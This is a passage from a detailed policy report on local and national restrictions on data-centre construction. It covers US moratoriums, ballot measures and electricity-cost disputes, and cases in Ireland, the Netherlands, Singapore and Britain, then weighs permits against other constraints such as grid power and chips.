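| Heatmap Pro | All of 2025 | Cancelled | 25 | 4.7 GW |
| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
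| Data Center Watch | Second quarter of 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | Third quarter of 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

Both 2025 values come from Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update*. The second-quarter 2026 figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

Opposition has clearly grown since 2023, but not steadily. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* lists $98 billion of blocked or delayed projects for that quarter alone, well over half of the year's total. Their value fell by nearly half between the first and second quarters of 2026. The average value per project also fell, from about $3.3 billion in 2025 to $1.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Adding the periods together would overstate the total, because a project can be delayed in more than one.

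The group's public summaries for 2026 do not separate blocked projects from delayed ones, and it sells the project-level data. Heatmap Pro's count for 2025 is about half as large. If the two lists cover the same projects, this suggests that about half of those on the longer list were only delayed. TechSpot reports that more than half of the large projects the group began tracking in the second quarter of 2026 were disrupted in that quarter. But the group looks for opposition, so it probably overcounts projects that face it, and the share for all American data centres could be much lower.

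Dollar values are harder to interpret than project counts. The 300-megawatt Powhatan project and a $500 million, 50-megawatt proposal near Richmond both work out at $10 million per megawatt. At that rate, $130 billion would represent 13 gigawatts of data centres. But some announced values include the chips, which can cost several times as much as the building. In Clarksville, Arkansas, the city council authorised up to $5 billion in bonds to buy land for one data-centre development and up to $50 billion for equipment and improvements. If most of the $130 billion were for projects priced this way, it would represent far less than 13 gigawatts. The $79 million listed for Santa Clara, by contrast, is only what the developer paid for the property.

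A developer with no tenant and no power supply can also announce a project of any capacity. SemiAnalysis agrees that delays and cancellations are happening, but criticises reports on them that treat unfounded gigawatt-scale announcements as fact.

*Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts blocked projects at 8 to 20 percent of one year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies. These percentages match $64 billion and $156 billion divided by the $785 billion that the rating agency Moody's expected six companies to spend in 2026. The comparison exaggerates the loss because the $64 billion and $156 billion totals include delayed projects, and developers spend the announced sums over several years. Construction was still growing in the first half of 2026, when a record 7.5 GW was under way in the main North American markets, 25 percent more than a year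 earlier (Data Center Frontier, *CBRE*).

### Local moratoriums

Estimates of the number of local moratoriums vary even more. The National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that had tried to adopt a moratorium or permanent ban, most of them successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Good Jobs First, a group that monitors business subsidies, had counted more than 54 adopted moratoriums by May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). A third tracker, cited by the Miami Herald, listed more than 60 in force in June.

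These are probably undercounts. When Huron County, Michigan, adopted a three-year moratorium, it joined roughly 20 other communities in the state, according to *More cities are pressing pause on data centers as local backlash grows* (Kiowa County Press). At the high end, *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) counts 632 jurisdictions, using data from GatherGov, a company that extracts information from the meeting records of more than 9,000 local governments. This method will find moratoriums in small towns that never make the news, but it may also pick up proposals that didn't pass. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that most states had at least one moratorium by August.

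Moratoriums commonly last six months or one year. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, chose 18 months, and Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium that runs through 2031. Independence County cited its limited water supply, although nobody had proposed a data centre there. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes several places that acted without a local proposal. Harpersville, Alabama, acted after developers approached neighbouring towns, and Superior, Wisconsin, acted after Google proposed a $2 billion site across the state line in Minnesota.

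The number of moratoriums is a poor measure of lost capacity, because some of the places that adopted them had no project to stop. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that moratoriums will not slow projects already under way. A pause matters more in an established market such as Hillsboro, a technology hub near Portland, whose pause S&P Global describes as Oregon's first. S&P Global also quotes a warning that broad moratoriums can push developers towards places with more predictable rules.

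### Maine's veto and New York's order

In spring 2026 Maine's legislature passed LD 307, which would have been the first statewide data-centre moratorium, but the governor rejected it. The bill would have stopped state and local agencies from accepting applications for new data centres of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026).

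Governor Janet Mills vetoed Maine's statewide data-centre moratorium bill on 24 April because it did not exempt a $550 million data centre planned for Jay, a town that had lost its paper mill. Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* reports that the developer promised as many as 1,000 construction jobs and 150 permanent ones. Mills had asked lawmakers for the exemption and said she would have signed the bill with it.

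Governor Mills was therefore not rejecting moratoriums in general when she vetoed the bill. She called for the state to immediately start studying the effects of large data centres (Office of Governor Mills, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*). She also signed a separate law that excludes data centres from Maine's business tax incentives. The moratorium would have had little immediate effect on the national supply of computing power, since Maine had only nine data centres and developers were looking mainly at smaller projects.

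By May 2026, data centres had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of demand to New York's grid, including more than 8 GW requested in 2025, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center*. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, the country's first statewide moratorium. It pauses the Department of Environmental Conservation's discretionary permits (those that require officials to use their judgement) for building or expanding data centres that "consume or can consume" at least 50 MW. A developer therefore can't avoid the order by opening a large site at low power.

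Hochul has said the pause will last about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order sets no deadline. The pause ends when another state department completes an environmental study of the whole industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education are among those exempt.

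State lawmakers had wanted a lower threshold, and in June they passed a one-year moratorium on permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more. The Rockland County Business Journal expected Hochul to veto the bill after issuing the order.

Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* notes that the order does not prohibit data centres. Developers can presumably keep seeking zoning approval and grid connections while they wait. The order will therefore most harm projects that already have power and need only state permits, and developers whose lenders are deterred by the lack of a deadline.

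Few other states have gone this far. Data Center Watch counted moratorium proposals in 14 states in early 2026. One of these proposals, in Georgia, would have barred local governments from permitting data centres until December 2028, but it had not advanced beyond introduction by June, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*.

### The ballot measures of 2026

Voters have been much more willing than state lawmakers to restrict data centres. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026), an article for the election reference site Ballotpedia, reports that 46 of the 47 results up to 13 November limited development. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states on 3 November alone, and the industry's only win that day was in Harwood, North Dakota. The two counts are consistent if the other six votes took place on other days and all limited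 development.

Some measures changed zoning or required voters to approve new projects, while others dealt with noise, water or tax breaks. Advisory measures left the decision with local officials. The 46 restrictive results therefore don't mean that 46 places banned data centres.

The four measures scheduled for December show the same variety:

| Place and date | What voters decide | Direct effect on construction |
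| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarksville, Arkansas, 1 December (two measures) | Whether to uphold up to $50 billion and $5 billion in bonds for a data centre | None, but rejection would remove the agreed financing |
| Hollis, Maine, 8 December | A 180-day moratorium on data centres with at least 2,500 square feet of data-centre area | A short pause |
| Mandan, North Dakota, 15 December | A ban on data centres that need 25 megawatts or more | Permanent, unless the city later changes the law |

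Clarksville would lease the project to the developer's companies, which would pay agreed amounts instead of ordinary taxes. Residents forced the two votes with only 425 signatures for each. Mandan's ban is a response to a project, proposed by the developer Stark Power, that still needs the city's approval.

The places that voted are not a random sample. A measure usually reaches the ballot because a developer has proposed something or opponents have organised, and a town that is content with its data centre has no reason to hold a vote. Even so, a random sample might have produced similar results. Lichtenberg cites a Gallup survey in which 71 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre in their community. With opposition that high, nearly every town could vote against data centres even if a large minority in each one would accept them. For example, if opposition averages 71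 percent across towns with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 98 percent of towns would have a majority against. If the average is instead 59 percent, as in TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*, about 82 percent would.

Voters have also removed officials who supported data centres. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, they recalled two port officials in June 2023, and the new board cancelled a $100 million project the next month. In Warrenton, Virginia, every council member who had backed an Amazon data centre eventually lost their seat. Nationally, however, Data Center Watch finds limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decides elections.

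Petitions are a weaker sign of local opinion because people anywhere can sign them. One petition against a project in Tennessee collected more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter of 2026, over twice the total the group had counted nationwide in the first quarter.

### What residents and developers disagree about

Opponents most often mention electricity bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Supporters point to jobs, economic growth and tax revenue, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026).

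The jobs argument for data centres is strongest during construction. In Jay, the developer promised 150 permanent jobs from a $550 million investment, or one for every $3.7 million. Taxes are usually a better argument for the industry, as Prince William County's revenue from data centres shows. But a town that gives up most of the tax to attract a project receives much less, so the tax break can affect its revenue more than the size of the data centre does.

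Developers can reduce some of the other problems data centres cause. After residents and county staff objected to noise and appearance, DC Blox replaced its 195,000-square-foot proposal near Richmond with a single-storey building a third of that size, farther from homes. Closed-loop cooling reuses the same water, though critics quoted by TechSpot say very large sites can still strain local supplies. Closed-loop systems can also increase the electricity needed for cooling.

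The dispute over bills is the most complicated. A resident quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that households, not the developer, end up paying for electricity network upgrades. Whether this happens depends on how much new equipment a data centre needs and how the utility divides the cost.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so its fixed cost per kilowatt-hour is 10 cents. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the existing grid can supply them, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 8.3 cents and everyone's bill goes down. If the utility has to spend an extra $300 million a year on lines and power plants and spreads the cost evenly, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour rises to 10.8 cents.

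There is evidence for both effects. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in 2025 that states where electricity use had grown faster since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases. One would expect this where the grid had spare capacity, but PJM has much less of it. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of reserving power plants for the year starting in June 2025, or about 63 percent of the total.

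At that year's price of $270 per megawatt per day, the data centres' share comes to about $62 a year for each kilowatt of peak demand. A home that draws 2 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $125 more a year if its utility passed on the full cost. Some of this cost is for data centres that may never open, because PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand.

Minimum payments like AEP Ohio's can protect households from the cost of unused lines, but they don't prevent a regional shortage of power plants from raising the price of capacity for everyone. A town's refusal of a data centre doesn't prevent this either if the developer moves elsewhere in PJM. The town avoids the noise and loses the tax revenue, but its residents still pay the higher price for capacity.

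## What happened where governments restricted or eased construction

Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore have each limited data-centre construction across a capital city or the whole country. These limits are harder to avoid than a refusal by one American town, after which a developer can usually try the next town. Britain has recently tried to make data centres easier to build.

Ireland and the Netherlands publish official figures for the electricity their data centres use. The table below draws on data from Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) and Statistics Netherlands' *Data centres consume 4.6 percent of the Netherlands’ electricity*, and the growth rates are calculated from those data. Electricity use is a better measure of construction than announcements are, but it also rises when existing sites fill up.

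| Year | Ireland (GWh) | Growth | Netherlands (GWh) | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 2,182 | | 2,367 | |
| 2019 | 2,490 | 14% | 2,747 | 16% |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 22% | 3,183 | 16% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% | 3,730 | 17% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% | 4,306 | 15% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% | 4,489 | 4% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% | 5,093 | 13% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% | not yet published | |

### Ireland: a halt that took years to show

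On 23 November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told the grid operators to assess each new data centre by new criteria, including whether its part of the grid had spare capacity. The regulator acted on advice from EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid, according to a record from the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2024). A few weeks later EirGrid began telling companies that it would not connect new sites in the Dublin area until at least 2028, as RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium* reported. The regulator had decided against an explicit moratorium. But Dublin has 97 percent of Ireland's data centres, according to the law firm Matheson's briefing *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026), so EirGrid's refusal came close to a national moratorium.

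Data centres' electricity use still rose by 3,651 GWh in the four years after 2021, compared with 2,250 GWh in the four years before, and their share of Ireland's consumption went from 14 to 23 percent. RTÉ noted that many projects already in the pipeline could go ahead. *Ireland reopens the grid for data centres* (2026), by the market data firm DC Byte, reports that only one project with a connection offer from after the halt had opened by February 2026. Nearly all of the growth must have come from older contracts and from existing sites filling up.

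Annual growth slowed later, from 31 percent in 2022 to 10 percent in 2024. Percentage growth tends to fall as the total grows, but the annual increase in gigawatt-hours also fell by nearly half, from 1,261 in 2022 to 690 in 2025. A rule that stops new contracts but leaves existing ones in force would produce this pattern.

On average, data centres use less than half the capacity in their old contracts. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) puts that capacity at 2 GW, while consumption in 2025 averaged about 0.87 GW. The regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), cites a forecast that existing contracts alone will raise data-centre consumption to 14.6 terawatt-hours (14,600 GWh) in 2034, nearly double the amount measured in 2025. That forecast may be too high, because it assumed 9.4 terawatt-hours for 2025, 23 percent more than the CSO measured, though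 the two may not count exactly the same sites.

It is hard to say how much more Ireland would have built without the halt. EirGrid says Dublin could take so many data centres only because high-voltage lines built in the 1970s and 1980s had spare capacity, which has now largely been used up. It had also issued seven alerts about tight electricity supply in one 12-month period. Without the halt, more developers would have held contracts, but many would probably still have been waiting for power.

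### Ireland's new terms

In December 2025 the CRU replaced the 2021 criteria. A new data centre with a grid connection of 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more, roughly 10 megawatts, must provide power plants or storage of at least the same capacity, on site or nearby. It can't draw its full power until they are ready. Sites between 1 and 10 MVA need their own generation too, and smaller ones are exempt.

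Within six years of opening, all but the smallest sites must also cover 80 percent of their annual electricity use with additional renewable electricity from Ireland. A data centre drawing a constant 100 megawatts would need about 270 megawatts of wind turbines, assuming they produce 30 percent of their maximum output on average, plus at least 100 megawatts of plant or storage that can run on demand. The turbines can count towards that 100 megawatts, but only at a reduced value, because the wind doesn't always blow.

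In Dublin these terms are close to a refusal, because a developer needs a power plant to get a grid connection but can't connect the plant. A new generator adds to the surge of current that flows through the grid during a fault, and in parts of the city that surge is already near or above what the circuit breakers can safely interrupt. EirGrid therefore treats greater Dublin as fully constrained.

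The west of the country has some room. EirGrid thinks Galway, Limerick and Cork could each take 50 to 100 megawatts, or 150 to 300 in total. That is at most 5 percent of the further 6 gigawatts in which developers have expressed interest. There is also so much other work at many of the substations that EirGrid advises developers to expect new connections only from the mid-2030s.

Companies in Ireland also cannot easily run data centres without the grid, the way xAI did at first in Memphis. The CRU's decision confirms that data centres with no grid connection that run mostly on their own fossil-fuel plants go against national policy. Gas is running short too. The regulator's analysis, reported in The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026), found that 17 planned data centres would need as much gas as 2.6 million homes, which is more homes than Ireland has.

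Some of the lost projects have presumably gone abroad. The Irish Times' *Computing giants ‘pivoting away’ from ‘constrained’ Dublin as data centre hub* (2026) attributes the shift away from Dublin to power and grid access. But companies that leave Dublin rarely announce which foreign site they chose, so the evidence for a large fall in new Irish projects is stronger than the evidence for any particular destination.

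### Amsterdam's pause

On 12 July 2019 Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped accepting new data centres for a year while they wrote a policy. Officials mainly cited a shortage of space. The region's market had been growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, according to DCD's *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam’s data center moratorium*.

The pause barely affected construction at first because it did not apply to projects under way, as *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers*, from the trade association the Dutch Data Center Association, explained at the time. Companies still added 51 megawatts in Amsterdam in 2020, and the property firm CBRE expected a record 71 in 2021, according to the association's *Two years after the Amsterdam moratorium*. Data centres' electricity use nationwide kept growing by 16 or 17 percent a year.

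The limits that followed were also loose. Amsterdam left room for 670 MVA of data centres, and *Increasing control of data centre locations*, an article by the law firm Stibbe, describes a limit of 550 MVA in Haarlemmermeer up to 2030, on top of projects that already had permits. Computer Weekly's *Amsterdam to open environmental talks with datacentres* reported that the two limits would allow the industry to grow to almost three times its 2019 size by 2030.

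Yet people in the industry believe the pause did lasting harm. Edgar van Essen, who runs a local data-centre company, told DCD that Americans who saw the headlines assumed all of Amsterdam was closed and went to another city. According to the trade association's 2024 report, international demand, especially for large blocks of space, had dropped sharply and moved elsewhere in Europe, while demand had grown in other Dutch regions. In 2023 Amsterdam added 62 megawatts, the least of Europe's five main markets, and in the first quarter of 2024 it added none.

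The trade association has an interest in showing that restrictions backfire, and some of its evidence is weak. It counted 187 Dutch data centres in 2023, down from 189 in 2019, but their electricity use rose by 63 percent over the same period. Companies were running bigger and fuller sites, so the number of buildings is a poor measure of the industry's growth.

Figures for a single year can mislead, as a comparison with Dublin shows. London's 82 megawatts in 2023 was the second-lowest total among the five markets, so Dublin must have added more than that, even though it was two years into a much stricter halt. Projects with old contracts were still opening in Dublin. Amsterdam's total may have been lower because companies had decided against projects there in 2019 and 2020.

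Electricity consumption by Dutch data centres rose by 1,363 GWh from 2021 to 2024, the same amount as in the previous three years. Statistics Netherlands describes a slowdown because the percentage increase fell from 58 to 37 percent.

### The later Dutch limits

On 16 February 2022, the Dutch national government temporarily barred new data centres with more than 10 hectares of built floor area and a connection of 70 megawatts or more, except in two locations, according to a minister's answers to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2026). The government renewed the ban twice and made it permanent on 1 January 2024.

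The best-known project to fail was Meta's 200-megawatt data centre at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam. It had planning permission, but the state owned part of the land and politicians decided not to sell it. Meta gave up in 2022. The same political mood probably led to both the refusal to sell and the national ban, but the ban did not stop this project.

The national ban doesn't apply to a data-centre project in Amsterdam's port area because it covers less than 10 hectares, even though its three towers would use 99 megawatts, well over the ban's power threshold. The developer requested a building permit in December 2019 and received it in November 2020. It also secured grid capacity before the operator declared the network full, and the minister says it can keep that capacity. Even so, the data centre was still unfinished in April 2026, when one of its environmental permits was under appeal.

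Amsterdam has since become much stricter. According to the Dutch technology magazine Computable, the city's executive announced a temporary stop in late 2023 and later said it wanted no new data centres or expansions up to 2035. Projects that applied before 28 December 2023 can continue. In June 2025 the council replaced the 670 MVA allowance with a "no, unless" policy, according to a city notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). Developers now need an individual exemption from the zoning plan, which the city will grant only in special circumstances.

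By then, grid capacity was also limiting data centres. Commercial data centres in congested areas join a waiting list, and since April 2024 housing, schools and hospitals have had priority over them. In further answers to the Tweede Kamer (2026), another minister said that grid congestion, limits on nitrogen pollution and stricter siting policy were together limiting data centres. The nitrogen limits affect building across the Dutch economy, because nitrogen pollution from construction and generators can damage nature reserves.

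The Netherlands faced three obstacles at once, so the national figures can't show the effect of any one. Computer Weekly's *Dutch datacentre growth stalls while hydrogen remains untapped* reports that about 200 megawatts were under construction and another 200 were in doubt. Lifting the siting rules would not save those projects if the grid has no power for them. The effect of the 2019 pause is easier to judge because the grid was less congested then. The pause delayed some projects and moved others but did not noticeably reduce the country's total.

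### Singapore and Johor

Singapore is the clearest case of projects moving across a border. It has little land and imports nearly all its fuel, and data centres used about 7 percent of its electricity in 2020. Its trade ministry said that over about five years it had approved 14 data centres on state industrial land, with 768 megawatts of computing equipment. In 2019 the government stopped releasing land for more.

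Singapore ended its pause on new data centres in January 2022 but kept tight control of total capacity. Companies competed for a small allowance by promising efficient buildings and economic benefits. In July 2023 the government chose four winners to share about 80 megawatts: Equinix, Microsoft, the Chinese operator GDS, and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In 2024 it promised at least 300 megawatts more over the following years, and in December 2025 it opened a second competition for at least 200 megawatts.

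Before the pause, Singapore had approved roughly 150 megawatts a year. At that pace it would have approved about 900 megawatts from 2020 to 2025, but it awarded less than a tenth of that in its first competition. As in Dublin, older projects continued to open, and the government put total capacity at more than 1,400 megawatts in 2024. The rule therefore cut new approvals sharply without shrinking the existing industry.

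Many of the projects missing from Singapore appeared in Johor, the Malaysian state across a one-kilometre causeway. Johor had only about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021. By 2025 it had several hundred in operation and far more under construction or planned. The winners of Singapore's competition also invested in Johor. AirTrunk opened a campus there in 2024 designed for more than 150 megawatts, almost twice the capacity Singapore had awarded to all four winners combined. Equinix and GDS also opened sites, and Microsoft bought land.

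Few restricted markets have a neighbour like Johor, which is close enough to serve Singapore's customers with almost no extra delay and has cheaper land and electricity. Some companies would therefore have chosen Johor even without Singapore's pause. Many of its tenants are Chinese companies that wanted advanced chips outside China, and their largest projects would never have fitted in Singapore. Johor's growth is therefore larger than the demand that Singapore's pause displaced. The effect of the new American limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in the region will show how much of Johor's demand came from those companies.

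Johor then introduced limits of its own. A state committee set up in 2024 to vet projects had turned down nearly 30 percent of applications by November of that year. A year later the state stopped approving the designs it considered most wasteful of water. These rules were milder than Singapore's, and construction continued, but they show that a place that accepts displaced projects may later refuse some of them.

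### Britain makes building easier

The British government declared data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024. In January 2025 it announced AI Growth Zones, where it promises faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. A year later it had named five: Culham in Oxfordshire, north-east England, north Wales, south Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland.

Ministers can also decide planning appeals themselves, and in 2025 they used this power to overturn local refusals of large data centres at Abbots Langley in Hertfordshire and Iver in Buckinghamshire. Since January 2026 developers have been able to ask to use the national planning system for major infrastructure instead of the local one.

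The Iver approval did not survive a court challenge by campaigners. In early 2026 the government conceded that it had wrongly decided the project needed no environmental impact assessment, and that the court should cancel the permission. As with the Digital Gateway in Virginia, a procedural mistake delayed the developer longer than a careful review would have.

Grid connections have been harder to speed up than planning decisions. In June 2025, large customers were asking for 125 GW from Britain's grid, three times the November 2024 figure and well over twice the country's peak demand. Many of these requests are surely speculative, like those in Texas. A law passed in December 2025 gave the government and the energy regulator, Ofgem, powers to change the connection rules more quickly. In early 2026, both consulted on how to change them, according to CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand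 Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026). In June, Ofgem's *Demand connections reform update* (2026) still listed new contract terms for large customers as under consideration.

It is too early to expect much finished construction. Culham, the first zone, was less than two years old in December 2026, and building just the shell of a data centre in America takes about that long. Nearly everything operating in Britain by then had got its permission and connection under the old system. London still became the largest of five major western European markets under that system, with 39 percent of their combined capacity in July 2026, against 18 percent each for Frankfurt and Paris and 15 percent for Dublin.

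The government asked for sites that could get at least 500 megawatts by 2030, so the zones had better access to power than most places from the start. They would probably have attracted data centres without any change in planning rules, so when they fill up, that alone will not show that the policy worked. A fairer test would compare them with sites that had similar access to power but did not become zones.

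### If many countries had the same rule

| Case | New projects | Capacity or electricity use | Movement elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ireland, from 2021 | Almost stopped | Kept growing, more slowly from 2023 | Likely, but poorly documented |
| Amsterdam, 2019–2020 | Delayed by about a year | Little visible effect nationally | To other Dutch regions and European cities |
| Netherlands, from 2022 | Very large sites mostly barred | Still growing | Likely, but grid congestion had the same effect |
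| Singapore, from 2019 | Cut by more than nine-tenths | Older projects kept opening | Strong evidence of a move to Johor |
| Britain, from 2025 | More permissions | Too early to tell | Not yet known |

These results cannot simply be scaled up to predict the effects of a rule covering most of the world's data-centre markets. In each case companies could go elsewhere, so the local loss of computing power is larger than the global loss. A joint rule would close many of those alternatives, so its effects could be very different from those of the Amsterdam pause, even if the text were identical.

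Comparing a restricted city with its neighbours overstates the effect of the restriction when projects move to those neighbours. Suppose Amsterdam and Frankfurt would each have added 80 megawatts in a year, and a pause in Amsterdam moves 20 of its megawatts to Frankfurt. Amsterdam then adds 60 and Frankfurt 100. A researcher who uses Frankfurt to estimate what Amsterdam would have built finds a loss of 40 megawatts, although Amsterdam lost only 20 and Europe as a whole lost none.

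Ireland and Singapore are too small to affect the global price of renting a chip, so their limits did not make computing scarcer for everyone. A limit agreed by many countries would raise rents, and higher rents would cover the cost of building on sites that companies now reject as too remote or too expensive to power. Countries outside the agreement would also have more to gain by staying out. These responses would replace some of the lost construction, but we can't tell how much from these cases, because the limits did not change rents.

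Computing may also be easier to move now. Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore grew mainly as hubs for cloud services and internet traffic, which benefit from being close to customers and other networks. Training an AI model doesn't require a site near its users, so a national limit might drive away more AI training than earlier limits drove away cloud services.

Restricting construction in more countries would not remove the lag between a restriction and its effect on electricity use. Irish data centres could nearly double their electricity use by 2034 under existing contracts. If a wider agreement also honoured existing permits and connections, data centres' electricity use could keep rising for years after the agreement took effect.

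## How much permits limit building compared with other shortages

A rule against new data centres reduces the supply of computing only if companies could otherwise have built them. Every project needs permits, power, electrical equipment, workers, chips, money and a tenant. The item in shortest supply limits how much companies can build, and economists call it the binding constraint.

Suppose that in one year a country's developers have permits for 14 GW of data centres, power for 10 GW, chips for 11 GW and money for 15 GW. They complete 10 GW, because that is all they can power. Another 2 GW of permits would add nothing, and another 3 GW of power would add only 1 GW, because the chips would then run out. If councils withdrew permits for 3 GW, the effect would depend on which sites lost them, since permits and power are tied to particular places. Developers could still complete 10 GW if those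 sites had no power, but the country could lose up to 3 GW if they had grid connections.

### What each shortage would look like

| Shortage | What one would expect to see | Why it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permits | Projects with power, money and a tenant wait for approval | Developers may blame a permit when the project also lacked power |
| Grid power | Finished buildings stand dark, and companies pay extra to generate electricity | A late transformer has the same effect |
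| Electrical equipment | Long waits and large payments in advance | Cautious buyers order earlier than they need to |
| Labour | Wages rise and buildings finish late | Bad weather and poor planning also cause delays |
| Chips | Halls with power stand empty | The tenant may be waiting for a newer chip |
| Money | Approved sites with power can't get loans | Lenders may really be doubting the tenant's future sales |
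| Demand | Space stays vacant and rents fall | Rents also fall when supply grows quickly |

Weak demand did not limit data-centre construction in the first half of 2026. Data Center Frontier reports that only 1.4 percent of space in the main North American markets was vacant, and that tenants had already leased 80 percent of the capacity under construction. Chip rents fell later, in November, which would affect decisions about sites that open in 2027 or after.

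### Did half of 2026's data centres slip?

The best-known estimate of delays comes from the market intelligence firm Sightline Climate (2026), which predicted early in the year that 30 to 50 percent of the world's data-centre capacity due in 2026 would open late. It was tracking 777 large projects totalling 190 GW. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW, were due in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW had only been announced, although building typically takes 12 to 18 months.

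These figures don't fit together well. If 11 of the 16 GW had not been started and needed at least a year, nearly 70 percent would have been late. Sightline presumably thought some projects were further along than it had recorded.

*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) rejected the estimate in June. Its authors work for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own data on the same projects. Their satellite images showed that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW of their own sites under construction. They argue that Sightline's list is full of large projects that were never going to open in 2026, announced by inexperienced developers who often had no financing or equipment. Over six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1 percent for hyperscalers' own North American sites, and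 by less than 5 percent for sites that other companies build and lease out.

Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts both more delays and more construction. In the past, about 72 percent of American data centres due within a year opened on time, and the bank expected this to fall to about 60 percent. It still forecast that 13.7 GW would open in 2026, 61 percent more than in 2025. Construction can therefore reach a record even when many projects are late, because developers announce far more than they build.

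As of early December there is no final count for 2026, but partial evidence points to delays even as the total grows. In the United States, 2.2 GW opened in the first quarter, so meeting Goldman's forecast for the year required an average of 3.8 GW in each of the other three. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that SynMax, a company that analyses satellite images, found about 40 percent of the projects it examined at risk of delay. Some major projects were likely to be more than three months late. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* reports that OpenAI, Oracle and two other companies replied that their projects were on schedule.

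A report described in July by Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, gives the same figures as Sightline did in February (777 projects, 190 GW and 5 GW under construction), so it doesn't independently confirm Sightline's estimate.

None of these estimates separates the delays by cause. In February, Gittelsohn (2026) reported in *US Data Center Construction Fell Amid Permit and Power Delays* that American data-centre construction had fallen for the first time since 2020, and blamed a combination of permitting, zoning and power delays. By mid-year construction was at a record high, although permits and grid connections were not noticeably easier to get.

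### Contracts waiting for power

The cloud company CoreWeave had more than 4.6 GW of power under contract in November 2026 but just over 1.7 GW switched on, according to *CoreWeave's $132.5B backlog waits on 2.9 GW of power* (Sean, 2026). At the end of June, it had about 3.7 GW under contract and 1.5 GW switched on (The Energy Mag, *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion*). The gap grew from 2.2 to 2.9 GW in three months because CoreWeave signed contracts much faster than it opened sites.

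A company can have a gap between its contracted and live power even when nothing is late. If it doubles its contracted power every year and each site opens on schedule, 17 months after the contract, only 37 percent of its contracted power will be live at any moment, the same share as CoreWeave's. CoreWeave raised the lower end of its spending plan for 2026 because it expected to deliver capacity sooner than planned.

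Delays are expensive for CoreWeave, however. Its interest costs of $846 million in the third quarter were about four times its operating income, and its contracted revenue depends on delivering the capacity. Customers are helping to fund construction with about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits. Even so, a six-month delay might be dangerous for a company with this much debt, though a hyperscaler could easily withstand it.

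Microsoft's $5 billion cut to its 2026 spending plan is better evidence of delay. But the cut is less than 3 percent of the plan, and the reason Fitzgerald quotes, delayed "third party capacity deliveries", leaves unclear whether permits, power or builders caused the delay.

Hock Tan, chief executive of Broadcom, which designs AI chips with Google and OpenAI, said in September that the company could ship "significantly more" chips but that he was unsure customers could install them on time. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that he mentioned delays to building shells and a shortage of memory chips. Tan also said that Broadcom would raise its forecast if it could secure more supplies, so a lack of ready sites was not its only limit. Nvidia still expected demand to exceed its supply.

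Chips and sites seem to be scarce at the same time. Companies order chips for the sites they expect to have and look for sites to suit the chips they can get, so when one becomes easier to obtain, the other soon limits how much they can build.

### Following individual sites

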